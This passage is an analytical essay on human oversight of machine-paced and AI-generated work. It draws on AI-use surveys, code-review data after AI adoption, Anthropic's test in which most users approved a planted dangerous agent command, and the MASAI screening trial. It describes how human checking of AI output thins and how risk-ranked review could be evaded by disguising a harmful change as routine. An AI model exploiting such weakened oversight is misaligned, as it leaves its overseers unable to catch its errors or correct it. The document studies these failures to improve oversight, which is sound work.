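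If high demands and low control each multiplied the odds independently, the combination would multiply them by about 3.2 (1.70 × 1.89). The combined figure was 2.22, so there is no sign that the two do extra harm together. This comparison is rough because many workers with high demands also had low control and counted towards both separate figures. The researchers estimated that removing all job strain would have prevented 14% of new cases, assuming that the strain caused them. Low control covers much more than machine pacing, so none of these figures is an estimate of the effect of pacing.

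*Computers and types of control in relation to work stress and learning* (Kraan, Dhondt and colleagues, 2014) examined pacing directly, using a survey of 18,723 employees across the European Union who were interviewed at home in 2005. Some worked at the pace of traditional machinery and others at the pace of a computer system. In many call centres, for example, software connects the next call as soon as the last one ends, and in insurance offices it may set the order and deadlines of tasks.

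In an analysis that allowed for workload, computer-paced workers reported almost as much stress as machine-paced workers. Lack of freedom over the method and order of work was an especially serious problem for the computer-paced group. This fits the idea that control at least partly protects people from stress. A person who can't slow the queue may still cope better if she can choose which case to take next.

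Even adjusting for workload can't fully isolate the effect of pace. If pacing makes people work harder, the adjustment removes part of its real effect. Some of the effect of heavy work may also be mistaken for an effect of pacing if the survey measured workload crudely. Each person gave all their answers in a single interview, so people who felt stressed may have described their jobs more harshly. The survey is still the best evidence here that a pace set by software strains office workers much as a conveyor strains factory workers.

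### "Brain fry" among people who oversee AI

Long before large language models, *Current Status and Research Needs in Occupational Stress* (1981) forecast that computer control would create more mental and monitoring work, which would harm people's health, well-being and performance.

In 2026, Bedard, Kropp and colleagues gave the complaint a new name in *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"*. It reported on a survey of 1,488 workers at large US companies, run jointly by Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and the University of California, Riverside. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds*, 14% of the workers who used AI said that using or overseeing AI tools beyond their mental capacity had at some point left them mentally tired. People described a buzzing feeling, a fog, slower decisions and headaches.

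A worker who says yes to the question is agreeing both that she was tired and that AI caused it, but most people can't easily tell how tired they would have been without the AI. A yes also doesn't distinguish between a worker who felt this way once and one who feels it every afternoon. Finally, the question groups using a tool with overseeing it, although asking a chatbot for ideas and checking an agent's work are quite different jobs.

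*'AI brain fry' is real* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a survey in which workers whose AI tasks needed more oversight, such as reading and interpreting generated text, reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. These percentages come from questionnaire answers, so they don't mean that a reviewer tires 12% sooner. They do suggest that people find checking a machine's work more tiring than handing a task over to it.

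Workers reported higher productivity with up to three AI tools and much lower productivity with four or more. People who use four tools may have more fragmented jobs, in which case taking one tool away wouldn't restore their productivity. Among those who reported brain fry, 34% intended to leave their company, compared with 25% of the others. The group with brain fry included at most about 208 people (14% of 1,488). The gap is still probably too large to be due to chance, but people who already dislike their jobs may be more likely to blame the tools.

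AI also seems to relieve some workers. BCG says it can help people avoid emotional exhaustion when it replaces repetitive tasks and leaves time for creative ones. CBS News' *Is AI productivity prompting burnout?* says stress levels "dropped" among such workers. But a survey taken once can show only that people who used AI this way reported less stress than people who didn't, not that their stress fell. The employees with the dullest tasks to hand over may also have had calmer jobs before they used AI.

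The two findings are compatible because burnout and brain fry are different conditions. Burnout is exhaustion and negative feeling from long-lasting stress at work, whereas brain fry, as the researchers define it, is mental overload. A worker who no longer has to copy figures between spreadsheets may be less burned out but still be mentally overloaded after an afternoon of checking AI reports.

Some caution about the source is also reasonable, because BCG advises companies on how to reorganise themselves, and it recommended in the survey that they redesign jobs around AI instead of adding it to existing duties. That doesn't make the figures wrong, but they come entirely from workers' own reports, and the researchers didn't follow the same people before and after they took up AI.

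### A company where nobody ordered people to speed up

Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan of the University of California, Berkeley, spent eight months studying a US technology company with 200 employees. The company offered everyone subscriptions to AI tools but didn't require anyone to use them, ITPro reports. Ye was regularly on site, attended meetings and conducted more than 40 interviews. The work got heavier, with people working faster, on a wider range of tasks and for more hours of the day.

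In an interview with Counts, Ye described how this happened. Employees took on work they would once have left to a colleague or not attempted. They sent prompts over lunch, before meetings and in the evening, which filled the pauses in their day. They also worked on several things at once, with AI running in the background while they reviewed code or sat in a meeting, and some supervised several agents at the same time.

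This work was self-paced in the sense that people started and ended each task themselves. Nobody imposed a time window or a quota, and people often enjoyed the sense of momentum. But when they looked back over a longer period, they described feeling stretched and less able to switch off. People who control their own pace can evidently still set one that tires them.

The freedom may not last, either. Ye thinks that managers can come to expect the extra output that began as enthusiasm. A voluntary pace would then have become a quota without anyone at the company deciding to introduce one.

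The study is still in progress and covers a single firm, with no comparison group of similar employees who lacked AI, so it can show how work intensified there but not how often this happens elsewhere. Rogelberg writes that the heavier workload led to burnout and reduced efficiency in the long run, but eight months of observation would be a short time to establish long-run effects. Ye told Counts, more cautiously, that worse judgment and more errors can follow from constant switching and too little recovery.

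### Pace, volume, switching and responsibility

Julie Bedard, who co-authored the survey, told Rogelberg that for some workers "things were moving too fast". She also told CBS News that AI adds to people's workload and to what they are accountable for. When an AI tool speeds up, workers get more items, switch between them more often and are accountable for more of the results. Any of these could tire them even if they set their own pace.

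Responsibility is easy to overlook because it doesn't add to the number of items. Someone who approves ten AI-written reports a day may work the same hours as someone who writes one. But the approver could face questions about any of the ten, including parts she only skimmed, and she may worry about that at home.

A machine's pace can also lead people to switch between tasks. Jack Downey, a consultant who builds automated systems with AI, told CBS News that one task might take the AI five seconds, another 50 seconds and another five minutes. He fills the gaps by working on other parts of the project in several windows. The machine sets the rhythm of his work, but that rhythm is irregular and often slightly too slow. He can't rest properly during a wait of unknown length, and he has to recall where he was each time an answer arrives. If the tool were faster, he might switch less, but he would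 also have more output to check.

Neither the BCG survey nor the Berkeley fieldwork separates these causes. An experiment could separate them with the paired design that Mohney used for flashing lights. Two reviewers would have the same AI-written items, tools and responsibility for mistakes. One would decide when each item appeared, and the other would see it at the same moment. If the second reviewer ended the day more tired, the cause would be her lack of control over the timing. Further pairs could test the effect of speed by reviewing the same number of items on a faster schedule, and so in a shorter day.

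## How software teams absorbed faster code production

Surveys and interviews show how people feel about checking a machine's output. Software teams also have records of what reviewers do as that output grows, because their code-hosting system tracks who reviewed each pull request, what they wrote and when they finished. These records show which parts of the work reviewers gave up, though not how carefully anyone read the code.

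Once a reviewer approves a pull request, someone merges it, adding the change to the shared code. The most obvious purpose of review is to catch defects before they reach users. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) lists others, including passing on knowledge, training new colleagues and keeping the team aware of what is changing. Many teams also use automated reviewers, programs that read a change and post comments within minutes.

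### A target of twice the output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a public target for each engineer to merge twice as many pull requests with the help of AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, by Hao He and colleagues, examines what followed. The November 2026 version covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company did not reach the target until the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

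To estimate how much of this increase AI caused, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they first used an AI tool. The sample was the 564 developers with at least three active months, of whom 451 took up AI and 113 never did. Their preferred analysis compared people only within the same month, which removes company-wide effects such as holidays or pressure from the target. The method assumes that without AI, the output of developers who took it up would have changed as much as that of the colleagues they were compared with. The adopters' output was flat in the months before they started, which supports this assumption.

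By this comparison, output rose about 12% when a developer started using AI and was 46% higher at the level of use people had reached by April 2026. Two stricter methods, which compare each developer only with colleagues who hadn't yet started, gave average gains of 14% and 18%, but neither was statistically significant at the 5% level. AI probably raised output, but by an uncertain amount. This matters less for reviewers, who had to handle the extra pull requests whatever caused them. By the end of the study, AI tools were writing about 90% of the company's pull requests.

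Developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting the same work into smaller pull requests, which would have left reviewers with no more code to read. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so a count of pull requests understates how much the reviewers' work increased.

### Where the extra pull requests went

Between early 2025 and April 2026, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. The company's totals imply that the number of active authors also grew about 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer rose because the average author produced about twice as many pull requests.

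Over the same period, the share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a human-written comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while silent approvals stayed at about half. These percentages hide how much the totals grew. Suppose the company had 100 pull requests at first and 310 later:

| | Share at first | Share later | Number at first | Number later | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
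| Human-written comment | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 | 1.7 times |
| Silent approval only | 50% | 47% | 50 | 146 | 2.9 times |
| No human review | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 | 9 times |
| Automated review (overlaps with the other rows) | 19% | 84% | 19 | 260 | 14 times |

The number of pull requests with a human-written comment rose by two-thirds, even though their share of all pull requests nearly halved. There were 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each commented on only about 10% more pull requests than before, on average. He and colleagues similarly found, in a separate count, that the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while that reviewer's approvals without comment roughly doubled.

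Of the 210 extra pull requests in the example, human reviewers commented on 26, approved 96 without comment, and did not review 88. Almost nine-tenths received no human comment, and reviewers seem to have done roughly the same amount of careful work as before.

The arithmetic assumes that the percentages and the volumes start from the same months, which may not be exactly right. The share of merged pull requests with a human comment had peaked at about 48% before the target. Starting from that figure, the number of commented pull requests would have grown about 1.4 times, slightly less than the number of reviewers did, and the conclusion would be much the same.

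Comments are also an imperfect measure of care, because a reviewer can read a pull request thoroughly and approve it silently, or comment only to say thanks. But each reviewer was silently approving about twice as many pull requests, and the typical pull request was longer. To read them all as closely as before, reviewers would have needed more than twice as much time or a faster way to read code.

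Software took over much of the checking that people gave up, and automated review overtook human review within months of the target. When an automated reviewer only comments, a person still has to decide whether to approve the code, although automation bias may influence that decision. Nobody has to look at the code if the software approves it. According to *Who Approved This?* (2026), a study of coding agents at a financial technology start-up, the review agents at the AI company Anthropic comment on nearly all its internal pull requests but don't approve them, while the one offered by GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, can approve pull requests. Late in the study, the start-up began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval.

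This helped shorten the queue, though not for pull requests that people reviewed closely. At the peak in 2025, the slowest tenth of all pull requests took more than about 66 hours from start to finish. That figure fell in early 2026 because more of the company's code bypassed the slow queue. Among pull requests with a human comment, the slowest tenth took more than 63 hours before the surge, more than 114 at its peak and still more than 73 in 2026.

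AI-written code also took longer to get through review. He et al. compared AI-written pull requests with others of similar size by the same author in the same month. After the company set its target, the AI-written ones took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge and drew about 9% more human comments, but they didn't go through more rounds of revision. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations that did find more rounds, 11.8% more when people reviewed AI-generated code than when they reviewed human-written code. Neither analysis found that AI-written code needed less attention per item, which would have offset some of the growth in volume.

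### Whether quality fell

If reviewers had let many more faulty changes through, the company should have had to undo more of them. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo earlier changes, fell slightly over the study. In the researchers' model, reverts per developer grew 1.4 times while all pull requests grew 1.8 times.

He and colleagues also checked whether AI-written changes needed more repairs. In the week after submitting an AI-written change, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same codebase than after submitting other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, which a defect wouldn't cause. People who submitted AI-written code seem to have been busier in general, and a direct test showed no significant excess of fixes over features (0.3 points, p = 0.78). That result implies a margin of error of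 about two points, so the test could have missed a modest increase in repairs.

This comparison also can't show the effect of thinner review. AI-written pull requests were about as likely as others to get a human review, so both went through the same weakened process. If that process let more defects through in both, the difference between them might not change. Only the company-wide trend in reverts bears directly on the question, and it captures a fault only if someone notices it soon and undoes the change instead of patching it. It would miss a security hole that nobody has found, or a design that makes later changes harder.

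Less reassuringly, bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, faster than pull requests as a whole, rising from about 14% of a developer's pull requests to about 20%. Developers may have used AI to clear a backlog of old bugs, or they may have been repairing new ones. Some of the increase may also come from easier detection, because AI tools write more regular pull request titles than people do, which helps researchers identify fixes. He and colleagues didn't have the company's list of reported bugs, which might have settled the question. They conclude that quality didn't drop suddenly and that they can't rule out problems that take longer to appear.

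### Whether the earlier reviews were needed

A more optimistic reading of the same results is that much of the earlier human review was unnecessary. Half of the company's pull requests were already being approved without a comment before the target, so for many changes the approval may have been a formality. Reviewers may also have concentrated on the changes most likely to contain errors, as recommended in Bartolucci and Vivo's model. In that case, the 65 pull requests they commented on in the example may have included most of those that needed a close look.

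The records can't confirm this, because automated review spread at the same time. Quality may have held up because the human reviews had caught little, or because the software caught much of what people would have caught. If the human reviews had been unnecessary, a company could drop them safely even without the software. If the software replaced them, the company now depends on how good that software is and on whether it misses the same faults as the AI that wrote the code.

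Both explanations also cover only defects. A review that finds none may still teach the reviewer how part of the system works. To study what programmers say publicly about this, Agarwal and colleagues collected 38,709 blog articles and Reddit threads, used an AI model to label passages in a sample of 3,100, and then worked out by hand what causes and effects the writers described. Many writers described teams merging code that nobody understands, which makes it harder to repair and extend. Agarwal and colleagues call this comprehension debt. They also describe a loop in which shallow reviews teach reviewers less, leaving them less able to review the next change.

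The loop is plausible, but it is a theory built from opinions, and vendors and enthusiastic early users write much of what appears online. Agarwal and colleagues present it as a set of claims to test. The company could test part of it by randomly assigning some low-risk pull requests to full human review and comparing them a year later with those that only software had checked. It would need to compare both how often the code failed and how quickly the team could change it.

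### Agents' pull requests on GitHub

One company with generous AI budgets and a public target may not be typical. Open-source projects, whose code anyone can read, provide a wider sample. Some of their pull requests now come from AI agents, programs that carry out a task in several steps and submit the result themselves.

The headline figures suggest that people rarely look at code written by AI agents. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) analysed 33,596 agent-written GitHub pull requests from AIDev, a public dataset. It found no recorded review for 61%. Of the rest, 59% were reviewed only by AI, 10% only by people and 31% by both. People therefore reviewed about 16% of all the pull requests.

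Much of this reflects the projects agents contribute to. Duma and colleagues also compared agent-written and human-written pull requests within the same projects, and their counts give a different picture:

| | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Any recorded review | 71% | 65% |
| Any human review | 30% | 31% |
| Human review and no AI review | 6% | 17% |
| Share of human comments that give an AI agent instructions | 26% | 2% |
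| Human review comments per pull request | 0.43 | 0.74 |

People were about equally likely to take part in reviewing both kinds. They wrote fewer review comments on the agents' work, though, and about a quarter of all their comments on it were instructions to an agent. The last row needs some caution because it counts remarks such as "thanks" as well as detailed criticism. A person may also look at a change and merge it without leaving a record of a review.

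Agents' pull requests drew fewer comments, but they were also merged less often. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compares agent-written and human-written pull requests reviewed by the same maintainers, the people who run a project. Someone other than the author approved 35% of the agents' pull requests and 53% of the humans', and nearly all of those were merged. Without such an approval, projects merged 12% of the agents' pull requests and 61% of the humans'. These figures imply that projects merged about 41% of all the agents' pull requests and about 80% of the humans'. Part of this gap has little to do with AI. In most of the unapproved human cases, the authors merged their own code, which suggests that many were trusted members of the project.

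Human review of agents' code seems to have become more common in open source, while it became less common at the company. Agarwal and colleagues followed projects over time and found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, close to the steady rate for human-written ones. Two of the researchers also worked on the company study, but the studies use separate data. AIDev covers January to July 2025, so Duma and colleagues' figures come from the period when maintainers were most willing to merge agents' work unchecked. Maintainers may have become stricter because they had no output target to meet and could refuse contributions.

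The comparison also depends on who counts as a reviewer. A programmer who checks code she asked an agent to write could be an independent reviewer or an author rereading her own work. In 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, nobody except the person who had started the agent examined the code, and the comparable figure for human-written ones was 21.5%. If that person counts as independent, people review agents' code more often than human code, and if not, less often. Safety depends on whether the programmer knows the code well enough to find its faults and is willing to reject something she asked for.

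### Do reviewers become less careful with practice?

While the data so far compare pull requests, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed individual reviewers in *Habituation at the Gate*. They analyzed 11,429 reviews by the 400 people in AIDev who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests, comparing the first half of each person's reviews with the second. The share ending in approval rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of people's reviews to 0.79 in the last. The median wait for a review after a pull request was opened grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5.

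Yu and colleagues consider three explanations for the rising approval rate of agent-written code: reviewers learned that the agents deserved more trust, a growing backlog pushed them towards approval, or they stopped looking closely out of habit. The researchers favour habit combined with a heavier workload. The pull requests didn't get smaller, and reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general, since the approval rate for human-written code fell in the same projects.

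Yu and colleagues' main evidence that reviewers became less careful is that those who approved more also commented less. But the same pattern would appear if the agents' code had improved, because better code gives reviewers less to comment on. The agents were updated during those months, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of the code's quality. The longer waits suggest a backlog, though they could also reflect a change in the time of day when agents submitted their work.

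A follow-up with the same data slightly weakens the case for habit. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, tested whether the comments got worse, as they might if reviewers were commenting out of habit. Reviewers wrote fewer comments, but the comments stayed about 17 or 18 words long and referred to specific pieces of code as often as before. The pattern resembles the one at the company, where people kept writing a limited number of comments while approvals grew. The study's finding doesn't rule out habit, because a reviewer who skims most of the code can still write a precise comment about the one fault she notices.

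### Approving an agent's requests

None of these studies could measure how many faults reviewers missed, because nobody knew beforehand which pull requests were faulty. Anthropic has published a test with planted dangerous items, although the reviewers were checking commands instead of finished code. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can ask the user for permission before it runs a command, such as one that deletes files. The agent decides when to ask, but then waits as long as the user needs.

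According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. All the post's figures come from Anthropic, the tool's vendor, which published them to explain why it was handing most approvals to an automated check by default. Anthropic reads the 97% as a sign that many people click without looking, but careful users would also approve nearly everything if nearly every command were harmless. The same users reject 39% of the agent's plans, which shows that they do object to some things. People may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, though, so the two rates measure different judgments.

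A test with planted commands provides better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research firm. They knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it would measure. Once in each session, the study changed the text of a permission request to show a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

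The fall could be the prevalence effect found among luggage screeners, or the testers may simply have stopped reading. The test can't separate these causes, because Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been the fastest clickers from the start. The testers had no code of their own at risk, so developers working on real projects might do better. Even so, 86% is a very high approval rate for an obviously dangerous command.

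Many users avoid the requests. Anthropic reports that 62% had at some point bypassed permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about one common type of command, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. As at the software company, people faced with many small decisions responded partly by making fewer of them.

They may replace some of that checking with supervision. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises another of the vendor's studies, based on millions of interactions. Experienced users more often let the agent run without approving each step, sometimes for over forty minutes, but they also interrupted it more often. Stepping in only when something looks wrong could be a sensible use of limited attention. But it puts the user in the radar operator's position, and a count of interruptions leaves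 out the problems the user missed.

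## Ways to fit the pace to the reviewer

Users who switch off an agent's permission requests cope with a fast machine by making fewer decisions. An organisation can instead slow the arrival of items, let the reviewer decide when the next one appears, shorten her sessions, help her stay attentive or choose more carefully what she sees. These remedies solve different problems. A break doesn't help a reviewer who receives 13 items an hour and can check only 12, and a limit on submissions doesn't help one who has plenty of time but hasn't seen a faulty item for a week.

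### Limiting submissions and unfinished work

Limiting intake slows submissions so that reviewers can check everything they accept. One way is to limit how much each person can submit. Naito reports that in 2026 arXiv, a website where researchers share papers before peer review, limited each person to two submissions a month. A year earlier, its computer science section had stopped taking review and position papers that hadn't passed peer review. A per-person limit caps the total only if the number of submitters stops growing. With 10,000 active submitters, the site could receive up to 20,000 papers a month, and with 15,000 it could receive up to 30,000.

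Open-source projects can restrict who submits code. *The Final Bottleneck* (Ronacher, 2026) describes how the project Pi automatically closes pull requests from people its maintainers don't yet trust. Another project, OpenClaw, had more than 2,500 pull requests open at the time of writing. If its maintainers reviewed 50 every working day, with no new submissions, they would need ten weeks to clear the backlog. Ronacher adds that maintainers can no longer merge many old requests because the rest of the code has changed since. Closing strangers' requests avoids that waste, but the project also loses good fixes from newcomers.

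A company can instead limit unfinished work. If a team that completes eight pull requests a day cuts the number open from 40 to 10, the average time each stays open falls from five days to 1.25, according to Little's law. A programmer who reaches the limit has to wait or help with the reviewing. But if AI tools keep writing code in the meantime, the queue forms on programmers' own computers, where nobody counts it. The limit works only if people stop producing more code than the team can review. The software studies described earlier didn't test such a limit, so the argument for it depends on the calculation above.

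Any limit on the number of submissions also encourages people to make each one bigger. Naito compares a patent application with three claims and ten pages to one with fifty claims, 120 pages and eighty references. He proposes scoring submissions on features that software can count, then capping the total score that reviewers accept in each period. Anyone who wanted to exceed the cap would face an obstacle such as a waiting period. Nobody would have to judge a submission's quality to apply the rule, which matters because reviewers lack time to do that.

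In Naito's simulations, the scheme postponed overload by a median of three years compared with only expanding review capacity. This advantage disappeared in most runs if the scheme's effect on the load faded within about six years. Naito assumed the simulation ranges rather than estimating them from data. The scheme would also delay honest inventors with complicated inventions, and he accepts that rich applicants could pay to avoid it.

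### Letting the reviewer call up the next item

With self-paced release, each item waits until the reviewer asks for it, so she doesn't miss the next one if a hard item or a brief lapse delays her. The best evidence that this helps attention is Mohney's small experiment with flashing lights, but self-paced release is easy to add when software already holds the items.

Releasing items at the reviewer's own pace doesn't increase her capacity, so if she is overloaded, her backlog still grows. Someone also has to decide what happens to an item that has waited too long. At airports, the conveyor sends undecided bags for closer inspection. A software team can similarly leave an overdue pull request unmerged, but this delays the work. If the team merges overdue requests automatically instead, more code goes in unchecked as the queue grows.

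A person who supervises an AI agent on a live system can't leave its actions to review later, because they may already have done harm. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the possible failures when several agents interact. It also describes approval checkpoints in the software that runs an agent, where the agent stops until a person decides. These give the supervisor back control of the pace but slow the agent down. If the checkpoints are too frequent, people may approve dangerous commands without reading them, as most of Anthropic's testers did.

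### Breaks and rotation

Breaks shorten the time on task, and they helped in Mackworth's laboratory. Among airport screeners, however, neither breaks nor shorter sessions clearly improved detection, except perhaps when bags came quickly. It might therefore make sense to shorten sessions at busy times and lengthen them at quiet ones, but the airport study didn't test this.

The European pattern of 20 minutes of screening and ten minutes away takes up a third of a screener's time, so an airport needs three people to keep two screens staffed. Rotation makes use of the ten minutes if screeners are trained for other work, such as searching bags. Very short pauses might also take less time away from screening. In the laboratory experiment that interrupted people for 30 seconds every five minutes, the pauses took up about a tenth of the time.

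A break can also make reviewers more likely to flag problems without making them better at finding real ones, as seems to have happened with breast-screening readers in England. A manager who counted only recalls for further tests might wrongly conclude that the breaks had improved detection.

### Feedback and planted faults

Reviewers rarely learn what they missed. Al-Shargie and colleagues report that feedback works well when it covers both hits and false alarms. A reviewer who hears only about her hits can improve her score by flagging more of everything. Their review also covers drugs, music, caffeine and weak electric currents applied to the scalp, with conflicting results. The current improved detection in one simulated air traffic control task but worsened performance late in another task. An employer would do better to start with feedback, because the evidence for it is more consistent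 and it has no medical risks.

To give feedback, an organisation has to know the right answers for at least some items. Airports do this by planting artificial threats in the baggage images, which also makes targets more common. If one bag in 1,000 contains a real prohibited item and the software adds 20 fake ones, the screener sees a target in about 2% of bags instead of 0.1%. Based on the prevalence effect, she should become more willing to report real threats, as long as the fakes look real.

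Measuring one person's detection rate takes many planted items. If a screener detects 80% of them, a test with 50 items has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, and reducing that to 4 points would take about 400 items. If she screens 1,000 bags a day and 1% contain planted items, she would need 40 days to see that many. Planted items are therefore better for comparing teams or tracking slow changes than for noticing that one screener's performance has dropped for an afternoon.

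To test software reviewers with planted faults, someone has to write a convincing fault and make sure nobody merges it. Anthropic avoided the risk of a merge by changing only the text of a permission request. Planted faults also measure only how well reviewers find the kinds of faults the testers thought of.

### Choosing which items to review carefully

When reviewers can't check everything properly, they can look briefly at every item or closely at a few. Suppose a team receives 1,000 items, of which 20 are faulty. It has time either to skim them all and catch 30% of the faulty ones, or to review 100 carefully and catch 90% of the faulty ones in that group.

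| Plan | Faulty items in the reviewed group | Share detected | Faults found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skim all 1,000 | 20 | 30% | 6 |
| Carefully review 100 at random | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |
| Carefully review the 100 ranked riskiest | 12 | 90% | 10.8 |

The last row assumes that the 100 riskiest items contain 60% of the faults. If they contain a share s, careful review finds 0.9 × 20 × s = 18s faults. This exceeds the six found by skimming only when s is more than a third. In general, the share has to exceed the detection rate for skimming divided by the rate for careful review. If skimming found 45% of the faults, the 100 riskiest items would have to contain more than half of them.

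A random tenth of the items would contain a tenth of the faults on average, so the ranking has to do more than 3.3 times as well as chance. Careful review without a good ranking is the worst of the three plans. The example treats all faults as equally harmful, but a real team might rank items by how much harm a fault could do as well as how likely it is.

The best plan still leaves eight faulty items among the 900 that nobody reviews. Unless the team samples those 900, it can't tell whether they contain eight faults or eighty, or when the ranking gets worse. Software that learned from past faults might give a new kind of fault a low rank, and with nobody reviewing those items, the team would never collect the examples it needs to correct the software. Someone who knew how the ranking worked could also disguise a harmful change as a routine one.

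The team could use ten of its 100 careful reviews on a random sample of the low-ranked items. It would then miss about one fault per batch that it would otherwise have found, or less if it dropped the lowest-ranked of the 100. The team would learn little from one sample of ten, which has only about an 8% chance of turning up a fault. But if it checked 300 low-ranked items over 30 batches and found no faults, it could be 95% confident that no more than about ten in every 900 were faulty.

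### The MASAI trial

A Swedish breast screening trial, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), tested this kind of selection. It randomly divided 105,934 women into two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In the standard group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, AI software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

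The software also marked suspicious areas on mammograms with scores of 8 or more. Radiologists could see the score from the start but were told to read the images before turning on the marks. They rolled a die before each session to decide which group's mammograms to read. Mammograms that the software failed to analyse went to two readers as usual.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the number of readings and the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, 2026) added the interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round or within two years.

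| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for further tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms among those recalls | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of known cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group and found 29% more cancers (confidence interval 9% to 51%). The number of false alarms hardly changed.

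Interval cancers matter because they include the ones that screening missed. Their rate was 12% lower in the AI group, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the AI group narrowly passed. The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* correctly reports that fewer women in the AI group developed these cancers, but chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.41). The result is good evidence that the reduction in readings didn't lead to many more missed cancers, but it doesn't establish that AI prevented any interval cancers.

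Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but the rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers there (82 instead of 93). In total, doctors found 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other. Randomly formed groups should have similar totals, and chance would produce a gap this large only about once in 50 trials. Some of the extra cancers would probably have appeared at a later screening, in which case the AI helped radiologists find them earlier. Others might never have harmed the patient, and finding them would then lead to unnecessary treatment.

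The types of cancer found are somewhat reassuring. Hernström and colleagues report that most of the extra cancers were invasive but small, and that low-grade cancers still confined to the milk ducts didn't increase. But Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion* that the trial's published analyses didn't measure overdiagnosis or deaths. This uncertainty also affects the last row of the table, because finding more slow-growing cancers would raise the share found at screening even if the number of interval cancers stayed the same.

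The ranking did much better than the one-third threshold in the invented example. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, analysed the first 80,033 women. In the AI group, the roughly 7% of mammograms that scored 10 contained 208 (85%) of the 244 cancers that radiologists found. The 85% leaves out cancers that nobody saw at the time. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the same version of the software gave a score of 10 to only 45% of the mammograms of women who later had interval cancers.

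Ranking alone may not have produced the gain, because radiologists also saw the scores and the marks. The researchers showed them the scores because they expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms when they knew a mammogram was low-risk and to miss fewer cancers when they knew it was high-risk, which amounts to a change of criterion. Radiologists still used their own judgment. Their instructions were to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, yet they recalled only 39% of the women the software flagged as extra high risk. A software team that copied only the ranking couldn't count on a similar improvement.

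The trial counted readings rather than hours, but Lång and colleagues estimate that one radiologist would have needed 4.6 months less for the interim group, assuming 50 mammograms an hour. The saving could be smaller because the suspicious mammograms that still get two readings probably take longer than average. Extra recalls can also use up the time saved. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* estimates that raising the recall rate from 3.2% to 5.5% would increase the work from 6.2 to 10.8 person-years, an increase larger than the saving from replacing one of two readers with AI. In MASAI, the recall rate rose only from 1.9% to 2.1%, so most of the saving probably remained.

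The trial used one AI system, one make of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists. According to The Straits Times, the researchers were still working on the economic analysis, and Gommers said the study "does not support replacing health-care professionals with AI".

### Mammograms that nobody reads

Most of the remaining work in MASAI was reading mammograms from women who were very unlikely to have cancer. In the interim analysis, 30,464 mammograms had scores of 1 to 7, and each was read by one radiologist. These readings made up about two-thirds of all readings in the AI group and found six cancers, or about one for every 5,000 mammograms. A programme short of radiologists would have an obvious reason to skip these readings.

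Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues tested that step in Spain. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that the study included 31,301 women and that radiologists left about two-thirds of the examinations unread. According to a summary on Cancer.fr, their workload fell by 63.6%, while the number of cancers found rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women. But recalls rose by 14.8%, more than the limit the researchers had set. The detection figures also leave out any cancers in the unread mammograms, which would come to light only later.

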